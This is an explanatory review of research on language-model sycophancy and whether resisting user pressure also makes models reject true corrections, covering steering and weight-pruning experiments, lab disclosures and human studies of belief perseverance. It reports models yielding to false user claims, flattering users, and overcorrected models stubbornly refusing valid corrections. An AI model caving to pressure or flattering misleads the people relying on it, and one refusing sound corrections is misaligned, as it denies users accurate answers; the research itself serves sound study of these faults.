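For each model, the team also averaged the changes in internal state caused by pressure and those caused by evidence, then measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average cosines ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. If yielding to pressure and updating on evidence use the same internal mechanism, training that weakens one would tend to weaken the other.

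This evidence is suggestive, but there are other explanations for the similarity. Both averages compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that doesn't, so both would include whatever effect any second message produces. Lee found a related problem when comparing the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. Their cosine was 0.785, but it still reached 0.6 to 0.9 after the labels were randomly shuffled, so Lee withdrew the measurement. Ma and colleagues confirmed that copying the activity of the selected components into another run reproduces much of the effect of pressure or evidence. They note that this tests each behavior separately, not whether the two share a mechanism. Comparisons of frontier models and experiments that remove weights address that question more directly.

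Ma and colleagues then tried to reduce yielding without retraining, by steering. This means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal state as it answers. In the orthogonalized version, they first removed from each direction the part it shared with the other:

new yielding direction = yielding direction − its projection onto the updating direction

They treated the updating direction the same way. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved with both versions of the note. Orthogonalizing raised the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36.

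The gains were modest. In the best setting for Llama 3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points (five cases) on a test of 120 questions. Updating rose by 4.5 points (three cases) with the reference note and 1.5 points (one case) with the user's version. With changes this small and 36 settings to choose from, some could look selective by chance. Gemma did best with the ordinary directions, which had not been orthogonalized. Lee's attempt on Qwen3-4B was not selective. It eliminated the abandonment of right answers, which had been 6.1%, but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Both experiments scored the answers without letting the model reason first, and Lee found the two behaviors hardest to separate under that condition.

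### What leading laboratories have disclosed

All these experiments used open models, most of them small. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, was released in 2024. Leading AI labs also train against sycophancy, but they have published little about whether their models then refuse true corrections.

Anthropic has made the clearest admission of overcorrection. In December 2025, it reported that it had emphasized pushback in training Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that this could feel excessive to users. It reduced the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, the models took over old conversations in which earlier versions of Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku changed course appropriately 37% of the time, and Opus 10%. Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Its report describes how the pushback felt to users and doesn't show that Haiku rejected more true corrections.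 OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-4o concerns the opposite fault, too much agreement.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training newer models to withstand pushback. Claude gave sycophantic replies in 18% of conversations about personal guidance in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships based on the ways people push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's guidelines for Claude's behavior. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the drop to the new training data alone, because much else changed between the models.

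Anthropic doesn't report how often the new models accept valid corrections. One of the criteria for its automatic grader was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, so a model that had simply become more stubborn might also have scored better. One form of pushback in the training scenarios was a flood of one-sided detail. In a conversation about a relationship, such detail can be pressure, but it can also be information that should change the advice.

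## Whether caving in and accepting correction share one mechanism

Ma and colleagues found that yielding and updating rely on overlapping components, which bears on a wider dispute about what sycophancy is. On one view, a sycophantic model has the right answer but gives another to please the user, so developers should be able to remove the habit without making the model worse at accepting correction. On the other view, the model treats a user's claim like any other new information and revises its answer, but gives the claim too much weight, so removing sycophancy will tend to remove useful updating too.

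### Approval or ordinary updating

The approval view starts from how developers train models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Itai Shapira and two colleagues note that some sycophantic behaviors can grow stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), perhaps because people prefer responses that affirm their position. They propose a change to training that blocks this increase and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

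Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) explicitly assume in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that a model's behavior has an honest component separable from its sycophancy. Their method samples a group of responses to one question, each with an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group will answer. The reward favors answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. On true-or-false questions, the training cut the share of answers that flipped under user pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Neither figure measures whether the model still accepts true corrections. The reward doesn't use the correct answer, so it would favor an honestly reported outdated belief as much as a true one.

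Shapira and colleagues argue for the updating view in their later paper. They don't deny that training on human preferences rewards agreement, but they claim the resulting behavior is mostly a general tendency to revise answers based on context, giving too much weight to what the user asserts.

### The same claim from different speakers

If models defer to users only to please them, the same claim should sway a model much less when it comes from someone other than the user. To test this, the team took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, had picked as most plausible. They tested two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra.

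The endorsement came from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend with no credentials, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool. Models followed all of these to some degree. They adopted the wrong answer somewhat more often when the user endorsed it than when the friend did, so being the user carries some extra weight, but they adopted it far more often when a credible source endorsed it than when the user did.

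When the user endorsed one wrong answer and an outside source endorsed another, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often, in many cases by a large margin. They were especially likely to accept an answer returned by a tool. Most models were nearly as likely to accept it when the user only said that the tool had returned it, which a user could easily make up.

The team also varied the source's stated accuracy, setting it at 20%, 50% or 90%. Models adopted the source's answer more often when this figure was higher, as one would expect if they were treating the claim as evidence.

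### Why a wrong answer can be a good update

Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is correct. Every claim in those tests was false, so scoring by outcome would count each change of answer as an error. It would also judge the model on information it could not have used, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess is sometimes right.

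A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. On a question with ten options, a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and a rival 5%, which makes its own answer 18 times as likely. A source that is right 90% of the time then endorses the rival. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, this endorsement is 81 times as likely if the rival is right as it is if the model's answer is right. Because 81 is more than 18, the model should switch, even if the source is wrong this time. If the source is right only half the time, the endorsement is nine times as likely, which is less than 18, so the model should keep its answer.

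By the same standard, a model that drops its answer because of a user's unsupported guess has updated badly even if the guess is correct. *BASIL* (2025) measures such overreaction by asking a model for its probabilities before and after it sees the evidence, then comparing the later figure with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's initial probabilities. Shapira and colleagues caution that in ordinary conversation, usually nobody knows how informative a source is, so Bayes' rule can seldom give an exact target.

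### Whether it matters who sees the answer

A model might also agree with users just because they will read its answer. In another test, the team told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both versions of the instructions said that only factual correctness counted toward the score. The user's false claim shifted answers by similar amounts in both versions.

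To check whether models had ignored the instructions about who would read the answer, the researchers asked them who would receive it. They also had models choose between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number regardless. The researchers report that models understood the arrangement and took it into account when the audience affected which option was better.

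This is good evidence that models don't work out for each question whether agreeing will please someone. It is weaker evidence about where the behavior comes from. A model that learned to agree because agreement earned high ratings could keep agreeing when nobody is rating it. Telling models in both versions that only correctness counted may also have hidden an effect that appears in ordinary use.

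An audience does seem to matter when there is no correct answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a meeting room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. Four of the six models switched to the colleagues' choice more often when votes were public than when they were anonymous. Five switched more often when the vote would affect later evaluations.

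Psychologists distinguish conforming to gain acceptance from conforming because others may know better. Bito and colleagues found signs of both, and their analysis of one model's internal states suggests that the two work differently. Approval may therefore influence answers on matters of taste more than answers to the factual questions that Shapira and colleagues asked.

### Models that resist users also resist experts

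Shapira and colleagues tested whether less sycophantic models are more discerning or just harder to persuade. They added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, and had the user or an outside source endorse the right answer. These questions made up half the total. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

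Opus 5's resistance to user pressure seems to come mostly from a general reluctance to change its answer. It barely distinguished a user's hunch from a textbook, and it turned down most suggestions from credible sources, though half of all the suggestions were right. A test of user pressure alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead but would not reveal this reluctance.

That reluctance may be reasonable. A more confident model should change its answer less easily, and opening a suggestion with "A professor who teaches this subject says" doesn't prove that a professor said it. The averages also combine true and false suggestions, so they don't show how many true corrections Opus 5 refused.

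Comparing a model with itself avoids the problem of differing confidence. The team tried two anti-sycophancy prompts that mentioned only the user. One asked the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and the other told it to put truth above the user's approval. With either prompt, models adopted fewer answers from outside sources as well as from the user. Across the four commercial models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean perfect proportion. The correlation was 0.90 for two smaller open models, which the team also tested with steering.

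### Removing 1,000 weights

Two behaviors can rise and fall together without sharing any machinery. To test for shared parts, the team removed weights that support sycophancy from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then checked whether updating on other sources suffered. They estimated the effect of removing a single weight w with this formula:

predicted change in loss = −w × (rate at which the loss changes with w)

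The loss is high when the model finds a response improbable, so a positive result means that removing the weight should make that response less likely. The team chose the weights in three steps:

1. They averaged the predicted change over 512 examples in which the model had given in to an unsupported user. Half the users had proposed a wrong answer and half had only doubted the right one. Weights with high averages seemed to support sycophancy.
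2. They averaged the size of the change, ignoring its direction, over 512 ordinary examples of answering questions and following instructions. Weights with high averages seemed important for other abilities.
3. Within each of the model's weight matrices, they protected the 0.005% of weights that mattered most for other abilities and ranked the rest by their support for sycophancy. They then set the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in the whole model to zero.

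That is about one weight in ten million. No example in either set contained a claim from an outside source or a correct suggestion from a user, so the selection did not target useful updating.

Removing the weights also reduced sycophancy on examples that weren't used to choose them. On new questions with familiar wording, the rate at which Llama gave in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. When users challenged an answer it had already given, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%, and when they gave an argument for the wrong answer, it fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing.

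The models kept most of their other abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 57.0% to 57.7%, and its score on a programming test went from 64.0% to 64.6%. Qwen lost about four points on each. Both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they still used their context to some extent. The gentler anti-sycophancy prompt reduced Llama's yielding further, to 21.8%, but also cut its MMLU score to 35.9%.

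But both models became less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. The table shows how far a claim moved each model toward the answer that claim supported. The shifts are in log-odds.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
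| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 multiplies them by about 17. In Llama, removing the weights reduced the influence of users' false claims by 35% and that of reliable sources' true claims by 53%, so it weakened useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, respectively. The two behaviors share parts in both models, but suppressing sycophancy this way impairs useful updating much more in Llama than in Qwen.

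The researchers then reversed the approach and chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of these, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples recovered about 70% of the original weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so the overlap would fall short of 100% even if both behaviors used the same weights. Weights chosen for plain factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1%. The overlap between sycophancy and updating is far above that control, but a little under half the overlap between two selections for sycophancy.

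The shared weights may lead a model to repeat an option named in the prompt, whoever endorsed it, rather than weigh evidence. The factual-recall control doesn't rule this out, because it contained no claims. Llama's results are consistent with this explanation. Removing the weights reduced the influence of doubts, which name no alternative, by only 11% to 17%, compared with 35% to 53% for named answers. In Qwen, however, doubts lost about as much influence as named answers did.

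The intervention had no consistent effect on flattery or excessive validation. On average, Llama's feedback on users' arguments, poems and mathematics was as positive as before, and Qwen's became slightly more positive. Scores for validating users' views and accepting their framing barely changed. These social forms of sycophancy seem to depend largely on something other than whatever factual sycophancy shares with updating. A developer who made a model less flattering therefore could not assume that this had changed its openness to correction.

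### Room to reason

Lee's *Room to Reconsider* is the main evidence that yielding and correction can vary independently. Lee responded to every answer with only "Are you sure?", and Qwen3-4B corrected far more of its wrong answers when it could write a long reply. The same happened with other models and questions, though the gain was smaller for OLMo 2 7B.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
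|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With longer replies, the correction rate rose by 6 to 31 points across the four pairs of runs that Lee compared, while the rate of abandoning right answers changed by between −0.4 and +5.2 points. If a single tendency to change answers controlled both rates, they should have risen together.

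The break-even rule given earlier follows from a short calculation. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate and k the rate of abandoning right answers, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B on ARC, this limit was 93.2% and 85.9% of its first answers were right, so the challenges helped. For OLMo on ARC, the limit was 74.2% and 76.6% of its first answers were right, so the challenges hurt slightly, though the loss was small enough to be chance. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

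Lee also looked for a shared signal inside the models, using a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. Lee trained the probe only on questions the model had first answered wrongly, to predict which answers the model would correct, and then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the probe did better than chance in all three models tested and added information beyond the model's confidence, but with long replies it added no information beyond confidence.

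Lee concludes that one tendency governs both caving in and accepting correction when a model can't finish reasoning, and that the two separate when it can. The behavioral results support this better than the probe does. The probe read the model's state after the challenge but before the reply, so the reply limit could not yet have affected it. Its failure with long replies shows that the outcome then depends on what happens during the reasoning, but not that the two behaviors use different mechanisms while the model reasons.

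### Do the findings conflict?

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shapira and colleagues told models to return only the letter of an option. This is closest to Lee's short replies, where Lee also found that caving in and accepting correction were linked. Repeating the pruning experiment with full replies would show whether models still lose useful updating when they can reason.

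Reasoning seems to matter more for some questions than others. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) took cases in which models had given in to pressure about an image. It kept the pressure in the prompt but replaced the models' reasoning with the correct reasoning they had produced without pressure. This restored 79% of the right answers on visual mathematics problems but only 31% on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images.

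The challenges also differed. Shapira and colleagues named an answer in most of their tests, whereas Lee only expressed doubt. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming an answer can affect results more than the factor a test is meant to measure. They audited SycEval, a sycophancy test in which objections raised before a model answers had appeared to cause more yielding than those raised afterward. In its milder versions, only the early objections named an answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 points. When both kinds of objection named an answer, early objections caused less yielding than late ones in three of five comparisons. Qwen3-4B, the model behind several of Lee's main results, showed the smallest naming effects in that audit, so tests that only express doubt may understate how easily other models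 give in to a named answer.

"Correction" also means something different in each experiment. Lee's models fixed their mistakes by thinking again, without receiving any evidence, while Shapira and colleagues' models received a claim from outside. Thinking again can fix an algebra error, but a model can't work out the name of a chief executive appointed after its training cutoff. To update stale beliefs, it has to accept outside evidence, and the pruning damaged that ability. Room to reason might still help a model consider a report's date and source, though Lee didn't test this.

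Studies of internal representations also seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement) and agreement with a true one. In Qwen3-30B, the representations of the two were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25. Praise was separate from both kinds of agreement throughout. Steering sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 points on average across layers and changed the other behaviors by about one point.

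However, the main tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues covered only questions the model could already answer, so a model that agreed with a user's true claim wasn't accepting a correction. The results show that a model can separate true claims from false ones when it has the answer, but not that it can resist false claims and still learn from true ones when its own answer is wrong.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". This model also represented sycophantic and factual agreement differently, yet steering it away from agreement made it 20% less likely to agree with well-established facts. Buchan built the steering direction by contrasting all kinds of agreement with disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues isolated sycophantic agreement, which may explain much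 of the difference between their results. On items where the model started out about equally agreeable, even Buchan's broad direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with established facts by only 14%.

The answer may also depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that giving in on facts and giving in on opinions had similar internal representations in Gemma 3 12B but quite different ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

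The evidence suggests that caving in and accepting correction partly share a mechanism, at least when models answer without reasoning. Crudely suppressing caving can therefore reduce useful updating too, but that doesn't mean training has to. When Shapira and colleagues removed the weights linked to sycophancy from Llama 3.1 8B, the model lost more useful updating than sycophancy. Stengel-Eskin's team trained the same model, among others, both to resist and to accept persuasion. Afterward, it kept far more of its right answers under challenge and accepted right answers from others about as often as before.

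## What studies of people show about stubborn beliefs and lessons in doubt

Psychologists have long studied people who cling to discredited beliefs. More recently, they have tested whether lessons in spotting falsehoods, the closest human parallel to resistance training, also make people doubt true claims. People have motives and memories that models lack, so only part of this research applies to models.

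### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, false scores on a task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, the researchers told each student that she had got 10, 17 or 24 right out of 25. They then explained that they had assigned the scores at random. The students understood and accepted this, but those with high scores still rated their ability higher than those with low scores did, and expected to do better next time. In a second experiment, observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation, also kept their false impressions of the students.

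Ross's team found that a fuller debriefing generally corrected the students' views of themselves. The researchers told the students that the scores were false and also discussed how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

In most disputes, nobody can say exactly how far a challenge should move a belief. But Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) point out in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that if all the evidence for a belief turns out to be invented, the belief should return to what it was before the person saw that evidence.

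Stanford undergraduates read two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful man took more risks in one version and fewer in the other. Some participants explained the pattern in writing, and some then learned that the researchers had made up both cases. Finally, all of them predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would answer new test questions. The table shows how many more risky choices, in percentage points, they expected from the successful ones. Each group had ten people.

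| What participants did after reading the cases | Cases favored risk | Cases favored caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made predictions straight away | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained the pattern, then learned that the cases were invented | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned that the cases were invented, without explaining | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The debriefing should have eliminated the gap, but it removed only a little over half of it when participants had not explained the pattern, and about a sixth when they had. Anderson and colleagues suggest that once someone has thought of an explanation, it no longer depends on the cases that prompted it. A person who has reasoned that firefighters must brave danger to save lives still has that argument after the cases are discredited.

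Keeping some of the belief can sometimes be reasonable, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, because even an invented case can draw attention to a real cause. But that can't justify the whole result, because the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs about the same job, and at least one of them had moved away from the truth.

People can also keep relying on retracted information when nobody has asked them for an explanation. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, arson. Psychologists call this reliance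 on retracted information the continued influence effect. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of it and found that corrections removed most, but not quite all, of a falsehood's influence.

Kortukov and colleagues found something similar in language models, which were more likely to keep their old answer if the passage correcting it also mentioned that answer. The causes may differ, because readers of the fire story lost their explanation for the smoke without getting another, while the models' passages supplied a new answer.

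### Do corrections backfire?

A stronger claim, that facts entrench false beliefs, became popular after 2010, when the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments with mock news articles. One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who also read a correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect, and many people took it to apply to false beliefs in general.

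In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported a much larger test, with more than 10,000 people and 52 issues, many of them politically divisive. They found no correction that reliably backfired. People mostly moved toward the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side. Corrections may still backfire in particular cases, but there is little reason to expect it by default.

People can revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described an experiment with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. The correct answer is 97%, because each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by 7/3, so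 the four extra reds give odds of about 30 to 1.

The shortfall is harder to measure with real corrections, because nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of a fact-check. Researchers also disagree about how well some corrections work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their finding that attempts to debunk false claims about science fail on average and do worse than corrections in other fields. They were replying to Butler and colleagues, who hold that science corrections are effective.

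The kind of correction seems to matter. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 56 samples with 27,996 people, found that interventions had a small average effect, 0.16 standard deviations. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that checking the dates, timelines and numbers in a specific theory tended to work better than encouraging skepticism in general. Offering another explanation also seemed to help, as it had with the warehouse fire. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so these results don't prove that the method made the difference.

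### Games that teach doubt

Some psychologists try to protect people from falsehoods before they encounter them. They call this inoculation, or prebunking. As with a vaccine, a weak dose of manipulation should help people resist a stronger one later. Two well-known examples are the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which introduce players to common misinformation techniques.

Early studies of games designed to inoculate people against misinformation reported that players became better at spotting false news. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed data from five of these studies. In one, participants rated 18 false headlines and only three true ones, and the original team left the true ones out of its main analysis. That analysis therefore couldn't distinguish players who had become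 better at spotting false news from those who had become more suspicious of all news.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discernment separately from the acceptance threshold. They used receiver operating characteristic curves, which compare a person's ratings of true and false items at every possible cut-off, so that a general rise in doubt doesn't count as better judgment. Players' discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the games, a small but statistically significant gain. It rose by 0.09 among people who had played Tetris or done nothing, which could be chance, and the difference of 0.08 between the two groups could easily be chance. Players also became more reluctant to call any news true, by a statistically significant 0.41 standard deviations more than the others.

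The difference of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so the data are compatible with a modest improvement from the games. The rise in doubt depended on the headlines. In one experiment, *Bad News* made players more skeptical of a set of ambiguous headlines but had little effect on a set in which the true and false ones were easier to tell apart.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar drawback in widely used methods. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones from 1 to 4. In the United States, most of the methods lowered belief in the false statements, but most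 also lowered belief in the true ones, both there and in Poland. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points and in true ones by 0.13. Such coverage does more good than harm only where more than about 47% of the claims people see are false, assuming that doubting a true claim is as harmful as believing a false one and that harm is proportional to the change in belief. Fact-checks that named the person who had made the false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11, which reduces the threshold to about 23%. Hoes and colleagues argue that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so the share of false claims they see may be below even that threshold.

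Both kinds of fact-check improved discernment in the United States. None of the other methods improved it in the United States or Poland, and ordinary news coverage made it worse in Poland. All the effects had disappeared a week later in the United States, the only country where the team checked. In an *Author Correction*, the team later declared funding from Meta, Facebook's owner, as a competing interest.

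People may not need much encouragement to doubt. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) covers 67 papers with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, but in 203 of them they erred more often by rejecting true news than by accepting false news. This is hard to reconcile with Hubeny and colleagues' view that people's threshold for belief is generally low, unless people become warier when a researcher asks them to judge headlines.

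### The inoculation researchers' reply

Inoculation researchers answered with a larger analysis that also used signal detection theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments on 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved discernment and neither made people more skeptical overall.

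This is much more evidence than the five studies in the earlier reanalysis. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all of it came from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more experiments like them wouldn't remove it. Stafford still became more inclined to think that inoculation works.

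Another defense is that the skepticism comes partly from the tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that general skepticism may be an artefact of study design, for example when most of the items are false. People who see 18 false headlines and three true ones may reasonably conclude that most of what they read there is false.

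A better test can remove this effect from an experiment, but the effect remains a concern for developers because a model trained mostly on false corrections could show the same suspicion when people use it.

On present evidence, lessons in doubt can improve people's judgment or only make them harder to convince. The outcome seems to depend on the lesson and the material.

### The same lesson for people and models

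Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave the same kind of lesson to people and to language models. They first had GPT-4o label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. They used the labels to build a briefing on 13 groups of tactics, such as appeals to authority and to fear, covering how common each group was and which ones tended to occur together.

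Persuasion tactics are a poor guide to truth, because honest people also cite authorities and warn of danger. Guo and colleagues therefore wrote a separate reminder that a tactic shows how someone presents a claim, not whether it is true. In the version for models, they added instructions to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to be skeptical only of claims that were both implausible and full of tactics.

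The main test used GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023. The model answered as each of 50 simulated American adults and rated claims on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. All the claims were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also gave 749 real American adults 20 claims each, seven true and 13 false.

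The table shows the average ratings. A gap is the rating of true claims minus the rating of false ones. The models' figures count only the false claims that the model said it had no factual basis for judging, while the people's figures cover everything they rated.

| Briefing | Gemini, true claims | Gemini, false claims | Gemini, gap | GPT-4o-mini, gap | People, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 2.05 |
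| Asked whether the claim is accurate | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 0.24 | 2.17 |
| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 | 0.41 | 1.96 |
| Tactics only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 | 1.30 | 2.15 |
| Tactics and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 | 1.66 | 2.28 |

Briefing Gemini on tactics made it worse at judging claims. Its belief in true claims fell while its belief in false ones stayed the same, which halved the gap between them. Adding the reminder widened the gap to more than twice its original size and raised belief in true claims slightly above its level with no briefing. The reminder alone produced less than half of the increase in the gap, so the briefing was useful once Gemini had been told how to use it.

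The briefing helped GPT-4o-mini even without the reminder, though the model did better with both. A developer who tested the briefing only on GPT-4o-mini would have had no warning of its effect on Gemini.

People responded much less. The full briefing widened their gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics and barely changed on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 under all five briefings, so the lesson did not make people more cynical, with or without the reminder. But 15% of those assigned to a briefing on tactics dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, and those who stayed may have been more patient or motivated.

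Averaged over all the claims, GPT-4o-mini's belief in true news from after its cutoff rose from 4.03 to 4.69 with the full briefing, so a lesson in resisting manipulation need not make a model dismiss what it hasn't heard of. But the briefing on tactics made Gemini doubt true statements about these events, even though its training data run to January 2025 and it may already have known about many of them.

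Most of the 40 true claims also did not contradict anything GPT-4o-mini had stored. For example, it had no earlier belief about how many spectators would attend the Olympic opening ceremony. One exception was the claim that Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resigned in August 2024, which would contradict the stored answer of a model with an October 2023 cutoff. Guo and colleagues average such claims with the rest, so the experiment provides little evidence about stale beliefs. An AI model also wrote all the false claims, and the briefing might help less against falsehoods that people write.

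### What carries over to language models

People often cling to beliefs to protect their sense of self or their political loyalties. *The Totalitarian Ego* (Greenwald, 1980) compared the self to a totalitarian state that controls information and resists changes to what it holds true. Analytical thinking doesn't always reduce political bias. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 experiments with 11,561 Americans, found that people who scored higher on analytical thinking were more prone to partisan bias when judging headlines.

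A language model has no party to defend or embarrassment to avoid, so these motives poorly explain its errors. A model can imitate a partisan or learn in training to give answers its graders prefer, but when Shapira and colleagues varied who would read a model's answers to factual questions, its agreement with false claims hardly changed.

The firefighter experiments are a better comparison because the students had little motive to defend their beliefs. They had no stake in whether firefighters should take risks and had held their beliefs for only a few minutes. If a belief can persist without its evidence under those conditions, people don't need pride or loyalty to hold on to it.

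The mechanism that Anderson and colleagues proposed applies only partly to language models. A student who had written an explanation remembered it after the debriefing. A model can reread its own reasoning while it remains in the context, and Jeripity Venkata found that models held more firmly to well-known answers that appeared as their own earlier turn. In a new conversation that text is gone, unless the software saves it and supplies it again, but the model's weights remain. A stale belief in the weights may be supported by many related texts that took it for granted, such as articles on what would follow if someone proved the Riemann hypothesis. Those texts might help preserve the belief as the student's explanation did, but nobody has shown that they do.

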